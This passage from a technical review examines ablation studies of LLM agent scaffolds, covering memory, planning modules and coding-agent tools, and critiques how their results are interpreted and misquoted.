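The last of these tests the model rather than the scaffold. The others include both deletions and substitutions, a difference that affects how to interpret the largest number in the table, the 93% drop. An agent with no curriculum would have no task, so the researchers had to substitute another way of choosing tasks. A randomly chosen task can require a diamond sword when the character has no wood, and the agent may then spend four rounds failing. The drop therefore shows that the order of tasks is vital in Minecraft, but not that GPT-4 has to choose it. The fixed list is a fairer test of whether GPT-4 is needed, but its ten steps lead only to mining a diamond, which puts it at a disadvantage when the score is the variety of items.

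Removing self-verification also changes several things at once. The agent loses the critique of its program and can no longer stop early when a program works, which is also a problem in Reflexion's ablation of self-written tests. If each round of coding uses one of the 160 iterations, an agent that always takes four rounds can attempt only 40 tasks. That limit alone would reduce the number of items, although a 73% drop leaves about 17, well below 40. The full agent also uses self-verification to decide which programs to store, so removing it must affect the memory too.

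The Voyager paper reports more detailed results for the skill library. The next table gives the average number of prompting iterations needed to reach each goal, with three runs per condition. The first four goals come from ordinary play, during which the agent builds its library. The last four are new tasks in a new world, where the full agent starts with a library from earlier play and an empty inventory.

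| Goal | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |
| Stone tool | 9 ± 4 | 11 ± 2 |
| Iron tool | 29 ± 11 | 21 ± 7 |
| Diamond tool | 0 of 3 runs | 102 (1 of 3 runs) |
| New task: diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3 runs) | 19 ± 3 |
| New task: golden sword | 30 ± 9 | 18 ± 7 |
| New task: lava bucket | 27 ± 9 | 21 ± 5 |
| New task: compass | 26 ± 3 | 18 ± 2 |

In ordinary play, the evidence that Voyager's skill library helps is weak. The library made almost no difference to how soon the agent made a wooden tool, which is expected because it is nearly empty at that stage, and the agent without it made a stone tool slightly sooner. Only one of the six runs produced a diamond tool. That run used the full agent, but if the library had no effect, there would still be a 50% chance of the single success coming from the full agent.

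The new tasks provide better evidence, because the library saved iterations on all four. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 8-iteration gap for the compass is nearly four times a typical chance difference with three runs. The gap for the iron tool is also 8 iterations, but those runs varied much more, so it is about the size of a typical chance difference.

The new tasks are also closer to an ablation at read-out, because the full agent had already built the library and the experiment measured how much its contents helped at the start of a new game. In ordinary play, the ablation lasts throughout the run, and the full agent has to build its library before it can benefit from it.

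Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. AutoGPT completed none of its 12 attempts at the new tasks without the library and 4 of 12 with it. Voyager completed 11 of 12 without the library and 12 of 12 with it. Stored programs can therefore help an agent that did not write them, but AutoGPT with the library still did much worse than Voyager without it.

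### How a survey misquoted both studies

In the March 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du uses these ablations to argue that having a memory often matters more than the choice of model. Du writes that Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library and concludes that "the skill library was the performance".

The 15.3 comes from a different comparison, dividing the 92 iterations AutoGPT took on average to make a wooden tool by the full Voyager's 6. AutoGPT lacked the curriculum and self-verification as well as the library. Voyager without its library took 7 iterations, which is still about 13 times as fast as AutoGPT, so the library accounts for almost none of the speedup that Du credits to it. Voyager's results also give little support to the wider argument, since replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the programmer had one of the largest effects in the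 study.

Du also writes that removing reflection from Generative Agents made the characters' behaviour repetitive and context-free "within 48 simulated hours". Park and colleagues never ran a simulation without reflection. Their shared two-day simulation used the full architecture. In the interviews, the agent without reflection ranked second of the five conditions, ahead of the crowdworkers. The repeated lunches are an example of missing plans, not missing reflections. Elsewhere, the survey credits the town with months of coherent social behaviour, although the simulation covered only two days.

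Both errors make a memory module look more important than the experiment showed. Readers can catch such errors by checking which two agents are being compared and whether they differ in only one module.

### Removing a whole memory or part of it: BrainMem

More recent studies have tested memory on longer tasks and with more conditions. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for agents that do household chores in a 3D simulator. Working memory holds the last few actions and their results, episodic memory records past tasks and the locations of objects, and semantic memory contains general guidelines that a model writes after each task.

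Removing the entire memory lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 75.0% to 56.3% on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of 300 chores. The effect was smaller on EB-Habitat, a similar benchmark in other simulated homes, where the success rate fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. Part of the gain from memory comes from extra practice, because the agent with memory retries failed tasks and stores what it learns for later ones, although only first attempts count towards the score. The agent with memory also used about 40% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on the basic chores.

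Ma and colleagues tested the parts on 50 basic chores, so each chore is worth 2 percentage points. The success rate was 64% with no memory and 68% with working memory. Adding episodic memory raised it to 70%, adding semantic memory raised it to 76%, and adding a mechanism for updating memory from feedback raised it to 82%. The gain from episodic memory was one chore, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

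The parts also depended on one another. Adding the whole working memory to the bare agent raised its score by 4 points, but removing only the memory's consistency check from the full agent lowered it by 12 points. The first comparison alone would make working memory look like a minor addition.

Removing some of the older entries did no harm. The agent succeeded on 82% of the chores when working memory held the last five steps, compared with 76% for eight steps and 78% for ten. Ma and colleagues suggest that the longer records added redundant text. The difference is only two or three chores, but some factorial experiments have found that adding memory prompts lowers scores on average (see "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values").

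### Removing summaries, retrieval and forgetting: HeLa-Mem

In *BrainMem*, the bare agent had no stored experience. *HeLa-Mem* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the store in every condition and removed operations that work on it. Its system answers questions about long conversations. It stores each turn as a point in a network and strengthens the link between two turns whenever it retrieves them together.

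The three ablations used GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations with about 300 turns each. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. Multi-hop questions, as in HotpotQA, require combining several facts.

| Version | Multi-hop | Time | Open-domain | Single fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.04 | 46.23 | 29.50 | 45.04 |
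| No forgetting | 36.71 | 46.50 | 30.58 | 45.24 |
| No retrieval through links | 33.88 | 44.36 | 27.76 | 43.34 |
| No summaries | 30.17 | 42.19 | 24.51 | 40.46 |

Removing the summaries reduced performance the most, even though the original turns remained in the store. Generative Agents, which used reflections as summaries, had a similar result. Removing retrieval through links lowered scores by about two points in each category. Without links, the system could find only turns that resembled the question, so it would miss a turn about where two people met if the question was about career advice.

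Removing the forgetting mechanism raised all four scores slightly. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conversations too short to fill the memory with useless records. But their overall average fell from 34.74 to 34.28. A weighted average of four scores can't fall when all four rise, so the overall figure must either include other questions or contain an error.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because the full system's score differs between the main results and the ablation. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 51.89 on single-fact questions in the main results but 45.04 in the ablation. This gap of almost 7 points is larger than the effect of any removal on those questions.

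LoCoMo avoids the divergence problem from Generative Agents. Its conversations are finished before the test begins, so an ablated system cannot change what happened in them. This also means that LoCoMo measures whether a system can answer questions about the past, not whether remembering the past helps it act better.

### Replacing memory with the full history: MemoryArena

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to act on what they remember. Each task has several sessions, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a television, then a soundbar, and then a wall mount that has to be compatible with both.

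The researchers gave GPT-5-mini different kinds of memory. One agent received the full history of earlier sessions in its prompt. Others used either one of five "memory agents", which extract or organise information before storing it, or one of four retrieval systems, which search the earlier text. Replacing a memory agent with the full history removes the retrieval and the summaries but keeps all the information, so it is a substitution ablation. Every agent in the main comparison has some access to its history.

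The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed. The average also includes shopping and travel planning, where almost no agent completed a task.

| Memory | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average of five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Five memory agents | 10–24 | 11–19 | 25–45 | 12–14 |
| Four retrieval systems | 4–28 | 18–25 | 40–60 | 17–20 |

On average, replacing any of the five memory agents with the plain history improved the results. Du's survey instead reports that task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when the full history replaced an active memory agent. Du may have relied on an earlier version of the study, but the results published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning contain no success rate near 80%.

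External memory helped most with web search, where a task produces about 122,000 tokens on average and the full history becomes too long for the model to use well. Coding agents face the same problem and often compress their histories (see "Tools and context management in coding agents"). In maths and physics, all five memory agents did worse than the same model with its full history, although He and colleagues claim consistent gains. Only some of the retrieval systems did better, on just 40 maths and 20 physics tasks.

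The contrast was sharper with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In travel planning, it satisfied 89% of the travellers' requirements with its full history and 12% to 47% with external memory. In web search, it completed 6% of the tasks with its full history and 21% to 35% with external memory. The same memory module can therefore improve performance on one kind of task and reduce it on another.

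Two cases from He and colleagues show why. In a shopping task, a retrieval system failed to return the fact that the agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the agent chose an incompatible wall mount. The agent with the full history chose correctly. In a travel task, the full history ran to 20,000 characters, and the model overlooked the price of a lunch that it needed for comparison. When given a memory agent's 3,000-character summary, which included the price, the model picked a suitable restaurant.

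To estimate how much a better memory could achieve, the researchers gave the model the correct results of all earlier sessions and short descriptions of how to obtain them. Success rose from 26% to 42% in maths, but only from 6% to 11% in web search and from 0% to 5% in travel planning. Most of the remaining failures must come from how the model uses the information, which no change to storage or retrieval would fix.

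The benchmark cannot distinguish between memory systems when the model is too weak. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tests several of them on the same travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0% of the requirements with every system. Removing or replacing a memory system could hardly have lowered such scores, even if that system might help a stronger model.

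## Planning: removing written reasoning and separate planners

Most of the failures that remained in MemoryArena came from how the model used information it already had. Planning modules address this step by having the model work out what to do before it acts. Researchers use the word "planning" for three designs, and an ablation removes something different from each:

- Reasoning between actions: the model writes a short thought before it acts, for example that it has found the mug and now needs the lamp. Ablating this leaves only actions and observations.
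- A plan written before acting: the scaffold requests a list of steps and puts it in later prompts. The to-do lists of coding agents work this way, while Voyager's curriculum plans one task at a time. Ablating this removes the list, but the model can still plan as it chooses each action.
- An enforced plan: the scaffold blocks any action that departs from the plan. Ablating the enforcement lifts this restriction but leaves the plan in the prompt.

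### ReAct and reasoning between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent that writes reasoning between its actions, and the design is still a common baseline. The prompt contains a few worked examples with human-written thoughts among the actions and observations, and the model continues in the same format. The thoughts split a goal into subgoals, but they also track progress and suggest where an object is likely to be, so deleting them removes more than planning.

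The experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model. The researchers deleted the thoughts from the examples for the act-only version. For the reason-only version, they deleted the actions and observations, so the model had to answer from what it already knew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks. The ALFWorld scores come from the best of six prompts. FEVER is a benchmark of factual claims to check against Wikipedia.

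| Version | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Removing ReAct's thoughts lowered scores by about two points on the factual benchmarks, but by 10 on WebShop and 26 on ALFWorld, where the act-only agent often failed to break the goal into steps or lost track of its surroundings. Removing the actions instead slightly improved HotpotQA scores. In a sample of failed HotpotQA runs, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reason-only failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating the same thought and action.

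The 26-point gap on ALFWorld depends partly on the choice of prompt. Yao and colleagues also list scores for each of the six types of chore, which average 64% for act-only and 75% for ReAct. The act-only average is far above its overall score of 45%, probably because each listed score comes from the prompt that did best on that type. Choosing prompts that way would shrink the gap to about 11 points.

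To test whether the content of the thoughts mattered, the researchers replaced the thoughts with more frequent remarks that only restated the agent's situation and what it still had to do. The best prompt then scored 53% instead of 71%, and the average over six prompts fell from 57% to 48%, so the content did matter, at least for PaLM.

### Useful reasoning or similar examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, proposed another explanation for ReAct's success. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts always contained two solved examples of the same type of chore as the task, so the model might have been copying steps from the examples. The researchers tested this by changing the thoughts and the examples separately.

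The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an act-only baseline. The table gives its ALFWorld success rates in percent. In the placebo condition, each thought was a general encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
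| None (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts deleted | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example of another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Two examples of another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Deleting the thoughts more than doubled GPT-4's score. One failed ReAct run shows how a thought can do harm. The agent was holding a pencil that it had to put on a shelf, saw that the first shelf was empty, and wrote that it therefore needed to find another one.

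Moving all the thoughts to the start turns reasoning between actions into a plan written before acting. This helped all three OpenAI models, but Claude completed four fewer of its 60 tasks.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 fit that conclusion, since both models did slightly better with the placebo, but the results for Claude do not, since it lost almost half its successes. The differences are also uncertain, because GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks each, and the ReAct baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct was 44.7% in the 2024 version and 50.7% in the journal version.

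The similarity of the examples had a larger and more consistent effect. With two examples of a different chore, every model scored below 7%, even though the examples still included thoughts. A solved example of the same chore is a kind of plan, because it gives the order of the steps. The experiment shows that these models relied on a plan supplied by whoever wrote the prompt, and that writing thoughts could not replace it. The researchers never deleted the thoughts from mismatched examples, so the experiment does not show whether thoughts help at all in that case.

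They also repeated the tests on WebShop, but no version scored above 8%, which left little room for any change to lower the score.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared planning scaffolds on much newer models. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. It compared three scaffolds:

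- ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- Planner-actor-rater gives three roles to the same model. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back for a revised plan.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write one plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Five models each attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from its middle level, three times per question. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault.

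| Model and level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
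| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 accuracy by 10 points or more. Haiku's Level 1 accuracy changed by 25 points, and the largest difference in the study was 28 points, for Opus on Level 2.

The prediction that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 was only partly correct. On Level 2, the three Claude models gained 19 to 28 points, while the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet also gained on Level 1.

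Starace also expected planner-then-executor to be especially useful for questions with attached documents, where the order of operations matters. The test compared its advantage over ReAct on those questions with its advantage on the rest. With interrupted runs excluded, none of the ten combinations of model and level supported the prediction, and four contradicted it. But only 16 questions had documents attached. On Level 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all of their document questions correctly with ReAct, so a planner could not have improved those results.

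The last prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest model, depended on the scaffold most. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6 points. Starace concludes that better models will not necessarily make the choice of scaffold less important.

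### Why the GAIA study is not a clean ablation

The ReAct agent used a web browser that it had to operate step by step, while both planner scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Their advantage over ReAct may therefore come from better access to information. The difference in tools may also help explain why ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the planner scaffolds, since reading a page through a browser can take several calls.

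Only the two planner scaffolds had identical tools, and comparing them gives a different result for the stronger models. On Level 2, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace predicted. Gemini is an exception, scoring 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Because both scaffolds have a planner, this comparison measures what the rater and the revised plans add, not the effect of planning itself. They added little or nothing for every model except Haiku.

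The software fault also affected only the planner side of the comparison with ReAct. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read, which ended 314 Claude runs early, all with a planner scaffold. Counting these runs as wrong reduces the Opus gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out probably makes the planner scaffolds look too good, because the fault occurred in runs long enough for the scaffold to have removed earlier tool calls from the context, and such runs are likely to involve harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

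Finally, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off because reasoning made costs unpredictable, although the registered plan was to leave it on. This applied to all three scaffolds, so it does not directly favour any of them. But a model that cannot reason at length before it answers may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the results are weak evidence of how much a planner adds when the reasoning mode is on.

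### Storing and enforcing a plan

*Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, adding one planning feature at a time to the same agent, which controlled a simulated mobile robot. The first version had no separate plan, and the model chose each tool based on the instructions and the record so far. The second wrote a plan but did not store it, and the third kept the plan in the agent's working notes throughout the run. The last version also enforced the plan by allowing only the tool named in its next step, unless the agent explicitly made a new plan.

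Each model had 20 trials on each of three tasks: answering a question about a building's rules, guiding a visitor to a suitable laboratory, and returning to a landmark the user had pointed out earlier. The table gives total successes out of 60.

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 36 | 25 | 34 | 42 |
| Plan, not stored | 49 | 31 | 38 | 45 |
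| Plan, stored | 51 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Plan, stored and enforced | 50 | 43 | 49 | 51 |

GPT-4o gained 13 successes from writing a plan and almost nothing from storing or enforcing it. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the open models, gained ten successes from enforcement, more than from writing and storing the plan combined. A likely reason is that GPT-4o already followed its plan, while the smaller model tended to drift from its own. Mahmud and colleagues treat the results as trends because there were few trials. Even GPT-OSS-20B's gain from enforcement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

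On a physical robot, GPT-OSS-120B with the full system repeated 6.1% of its tool calls, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. Enforcement should reduce repeated calls, but the original agent also lacked a stored plan, so either feature could explain the difference.

Enforcing a plan helps only if the plan is right. An alternative is to leave the agent free and intervene when it gets stuck. *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that does this. Before each task, a planner writes a list of milestones and a second module adds advice, both drawing on records of similar tasks. During the task, a third module, the Hinter, runs only when the agent takes an invalid action or falls into some other trap. It compares the agent's position with the current milestone and suggests a correction. After the task, an optimizer tidies the plan and the record for future use.

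The ablation used Qwen3-32B on a set of formal planning problems. The full system solved 52.8% of them, and removing one part at a time gave these results:

- Without the Hinter: 41.1%
- Without records of earlier tasks: 42.5%
- Without the optimizer: 47.8%
- Without the added advice: 48.3%

Liu and colleagues never removed the planner, so their experiment does not measure what the milestones contribute. The two largest losses came from removing corrections and removing memory. The agent without the Hinter still had its milestones, which suggests that a plan written in advance is not enough when the agent cannot tell how to get back to it. But the Hinter also reads the whole trajectory and makes an extra model call, so some of its benefit may come from reconsidering the problem, much as in reflection.

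Replanning is just as hard to isolate. *ReHoPER* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly plans several questions ahead and chooses the next one to answer. The version without replanning follows a fixed list and stops when the list ends, so the ablation also changes how the agent selects questions and how long it runs. The paper therefore treats the comparison as a test of the combined design, not of a single mechanism.

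### Planners for models that already reason

Reasoning models often write a plan in their reasoning before they answer or act. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats such models as the simplest type of agent, with a single reasoning module. For these models, a separate planner may be redundant, like the notes and to-do list in the first section.

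Planning is hard to remove from such models, even by steering their internal computation. When *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tried to suppress it this way, the models kept planning, but their next plan was more often to finish than to start another round of checking. The unmodified models reached a first answer after a median of 8% to 21% of their reasoning, and 82% to 88% of their planning sentences came after it. Suppression barely changed the reasoning before the first answer. Much of what looks like planning in these models is therefore a decision about whether to keep checking. An agent that acts in the world has more to plan than a model working towards a single answer, so its proportions could be different.

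Deleting thoughts from the prompt's examples may also fail to stop newer models from writing out their reasoning. In the ALFWorld tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o scored zero in every version because it kept adding explanations to its actions, which the scaffold could not read. It did this without being shown how, even though it is not a reasoning model.

Training can also make free-form reasoning more important than a formal plan. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes an agent trained on examples that contain both. When the researchers removed the free-form reasoning from these examples, structured plans could not replace it, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 46.8%, the largest drop in the ablation. The ablation changed the training data, however, so the resulting model may have come to depend on reasoning more than an ordinary model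 would.

Other evidence suggests that an explicit plan can still help a strong model. *DeliveryBench* (2025) tests agents that run a simulated delivery business and compares planning first with directly choosing a single action. Planning raised the net profit of GPT-5, a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned more with planning, but its net profit fell because it also spent more. It recharged its scooter when the battery was already sufficient and bought items it did not yet need.

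A direct test would run the same agent with and without a planner, each with the model's reasoning mode on and off. A negative interaction would mean that the planner helped less when reasoning was on. None of these studies made that comparison, but Liu's factorial experiment found negative Shapley values for its planning prompt (see "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values").

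## Tools and context management in coding agents

The planning scaffolds in Starace's GAIA study differed in their tools as well as their planners, which made the effect of planning hard to isolate. Researchers studying coding agents have varied the tools on purpose. Most of these agents have a shell, which they can already use to search, read, edit and test files. Removing a dedicated tool therefore rarely makes an action impossible, but it can change how many steps the action takes and how much text it returns. When actions return more text, the scaffold has to shorten the history sooner.

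### SWE-agent and its ablations

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models need an interface of their own, just as human programmers work better with a code editor than with a bare shell. Their agent kept the shell and added four things:

- Search commands that list matching files or lines. If there are more than 50 matches, the agent sees none of them and gets advice to narrow the query.
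- A file viewer that shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time.
- An editor that replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, a program that detects errors such as wrong indentation, checks each edit, and the scaffold discards edits with serious errors.
- A trimmed history, which keeps the last five observations in full and reduces each older one to a single line.

The prompt also contained a demonstration, a worked example of a repair. The ablations used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. The scores are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied each tool's design as well as whether the agent had the tool.

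| Part changed | Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Editor | No linter | 15.0 |
| Editor | No editor | 10.3 |
| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7 |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3 |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7 |
| History | Every observation in full | 15.0 |
| Demonstration | None | 16.3 |

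A coding agent did worse with one search tool than with none. The tool worked like the search function in a text editor, showing one match with its surrounding lines and moving on when the agent typed "next". The agent tended to type "next" until it had seen every match, which could use up its budget of $4 per task or fill its context window. With no search tool, it used the shell's own search programs, which print all the matches at once.

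A tool can therefore hurt performance by leading the model into an inefficient routine, even if the model doesn't have to use it. If SWE-agent had come with this version, removing it would have raised the score by 3.7 points, and a reader might have concluded that coding agents don't need search. But the better-designed search commands added 2.3 points.

The editor mattered most. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use shell commands that handle multi-line changes badly and do not display the result. Failed edits also tended to be followed by more failures. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure.

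Removing only the editor lowered SWE-agent's score by 7.7 points, while an agent with only a shell scored 7.0 points below the full SWE-agent. The search commands, viewer and trimmed history therefore seem to have added nothing without the editor.

The paper's headline figure for the whole interface is larger, a 10.7-point gap between SWE-agent and a shell agent, but only SWE-agent had a demonstration in that comparison. The gap is 7.0 points when both agents have one and 9.0 when neither does.

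### mini-SWE-agent keeps only the shell

Some of the same researchers later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special tools and has about 100 lines of code. According to the project's description, *mini swe agent*, the scaffold adds every step to the history and never trims it. Each command runs independently, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next.

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard now shows results with mini-SWE-agent by default, so that differences in score reflect the models and not their scaffolds. Hu and colleagues used the leaderboard to compare mini-SWE-agent with SWE-agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the tasks and SWE-agent solved 9.6 percentage points more. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap was 4.1 points.

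The gap between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent has not shrunk steadily for every model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which collects published results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76.0 with SWE-agent and 68.4 with mini-SWE-agent. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scores 78.2 and 77.8.

By September 2026, agents could make almost all of these repairs with only a shell. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so high. A new tool could add at most 3 points to Claude Opus 5's score, so an ablation with these models on this benchmark could reveal very little. Two component studies from September 2026 leave more room for a measurable effect, one by using weaker models and the other by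 using harder tasks.

### Three parts varied over 176 settings

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built an agent with a fixed loop and varied three parts:

- Planning: the agent has to write a to-do list before starting any task of about three steps or more, and the scaffold shows it the current list on every turn. The ablation removes the list along with its instructions and reminders.
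- Tools: the agent has a shell, either alone or with seven tools for working with files, searching and fetching web pages.
- Context management: the scaffold uses one of five strategies when the history grows long.

The simplest context management strategy does nothing, and the run ends with an error when the history outgrows the window. The second, called elision, replaces old tool outputs with a short note that something is missing. The third also stores the missing outputs and gives the agent a recall tool to fetch them. The fourth has the model summarise old turns instead. The last combines all of these in stages: it elides old outputs when the history reaches 60% of the usable window, and summarises only if the history still exceeds 85%.

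The four models were Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each attempted all of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers combined five strategies with four window sizes to make 20 settings, then added one setting without planning and one with only a shell. Across four models and two benchmarks, these 22 settings gave 176 combinations.

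Context management helped most when the window was small. On SWE-bench, the four active strategies beat doing nothing by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

These gains come mostly from preventing crashes caused by context overflow. With the smallest window and no context management, 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs overflowed. No run overflowed with any of the four active strategies, and their success rates were similar, so plain elision provided most of the benefit. The strategies differed mainly in cost, and the staged strategy had the lowest average cost at every window size. With the smallest window, the largest Nemotron model cost $2.57 per SWE-bench task with elision and $1.45 with the staged strategy.

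The recall tool made no clear difference. Adding it to elision raised the score in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no model used it. These results are consistent with the tool being redundant, because the agent can usually recover an old output by reading the file or running the command again. The note that replaces the output suggests doing so.

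The researchers tested planning and tools only with the largest window and the staged strategy. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Full agent | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B, SWE-bench | 25.2 ($0.09) | 13.6 ($0.02) | 10.2 ($0.03) |
| Nemotron 120B, SWE-bench | 44.0 ($0.34) | 46.6 ($0.25) | 42.4 ($0.35) |
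| Nemotron 550B, SWE-bench | 65.8 ($2.33) | 67.8 ($3.31) | 69.4 ($1.11) |
| Mistral, SWE-bench | 68.6 ($3.14) | 69.0 ($4.65) | 45.4 ($1.72) |
| Nemotron 30B, Terminal-Bench | 13.5 ($0.14) | 9.0 ($0.08) | 3.4 ($0.02) |
| Nemotron 120B, Terminal-Bench | 28.1 ($0.28) | 28.1 ($0.38) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
| Nemotron 550B, Terminal-Bench | 44.9 ($2.43) | 46.1 ($2.52) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | 37.1 ($2.22) | 39.3 ($3.71) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

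Fan and colleagues conclude that planning makes weaker models more successful and stronger models cheaper to run. The evidence for weaker models comes from only one, the smallest Nemotron, which solved almost twice as many SWE-bench tasks with a to-do list. The other models did as well or slightly better without one, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Among the stronger models, planning cut costs on SWE-bench by about 30% for both the largest Nemotron and Mistral.

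The effect of the tools varied more. On SWE-bench, with only a shell, the smallest Nemotron scored 15 points lower and Mistral 23 points lower, but the largest Nemotron scored 3.6 points higher at less than half the price. All three differences were statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, where most tasks are shell work, Mistral did better with only a shell, although it cost more. With just 89 tasks and one run of each, that gain could be due to chance.

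### How each part changed the runs

To explain these results, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step, such as finding the relevant code, editing it or checking the result. Its labels matched human annotators' about 94% of the time.

Context management mainly lengthened the runs. With the smallest window and no context management, the median SWE-bench run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the right code. Active context-management strategies raised the median to between 50 and 180 turns. The agents went through the same phases in much the same order, but they had time to edit and test.

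Planning changed when runs ended. Without a to-do list, the smallest Nemotron's median SWE-bench run lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended without an edit. With a list, the median was 40 turns and 27.8% ended without an edit. But the list shortened runs for the two strongest models, cutting the median from 108 to 74 turns for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mainly because the agents spent less time rechecking a finished edit.

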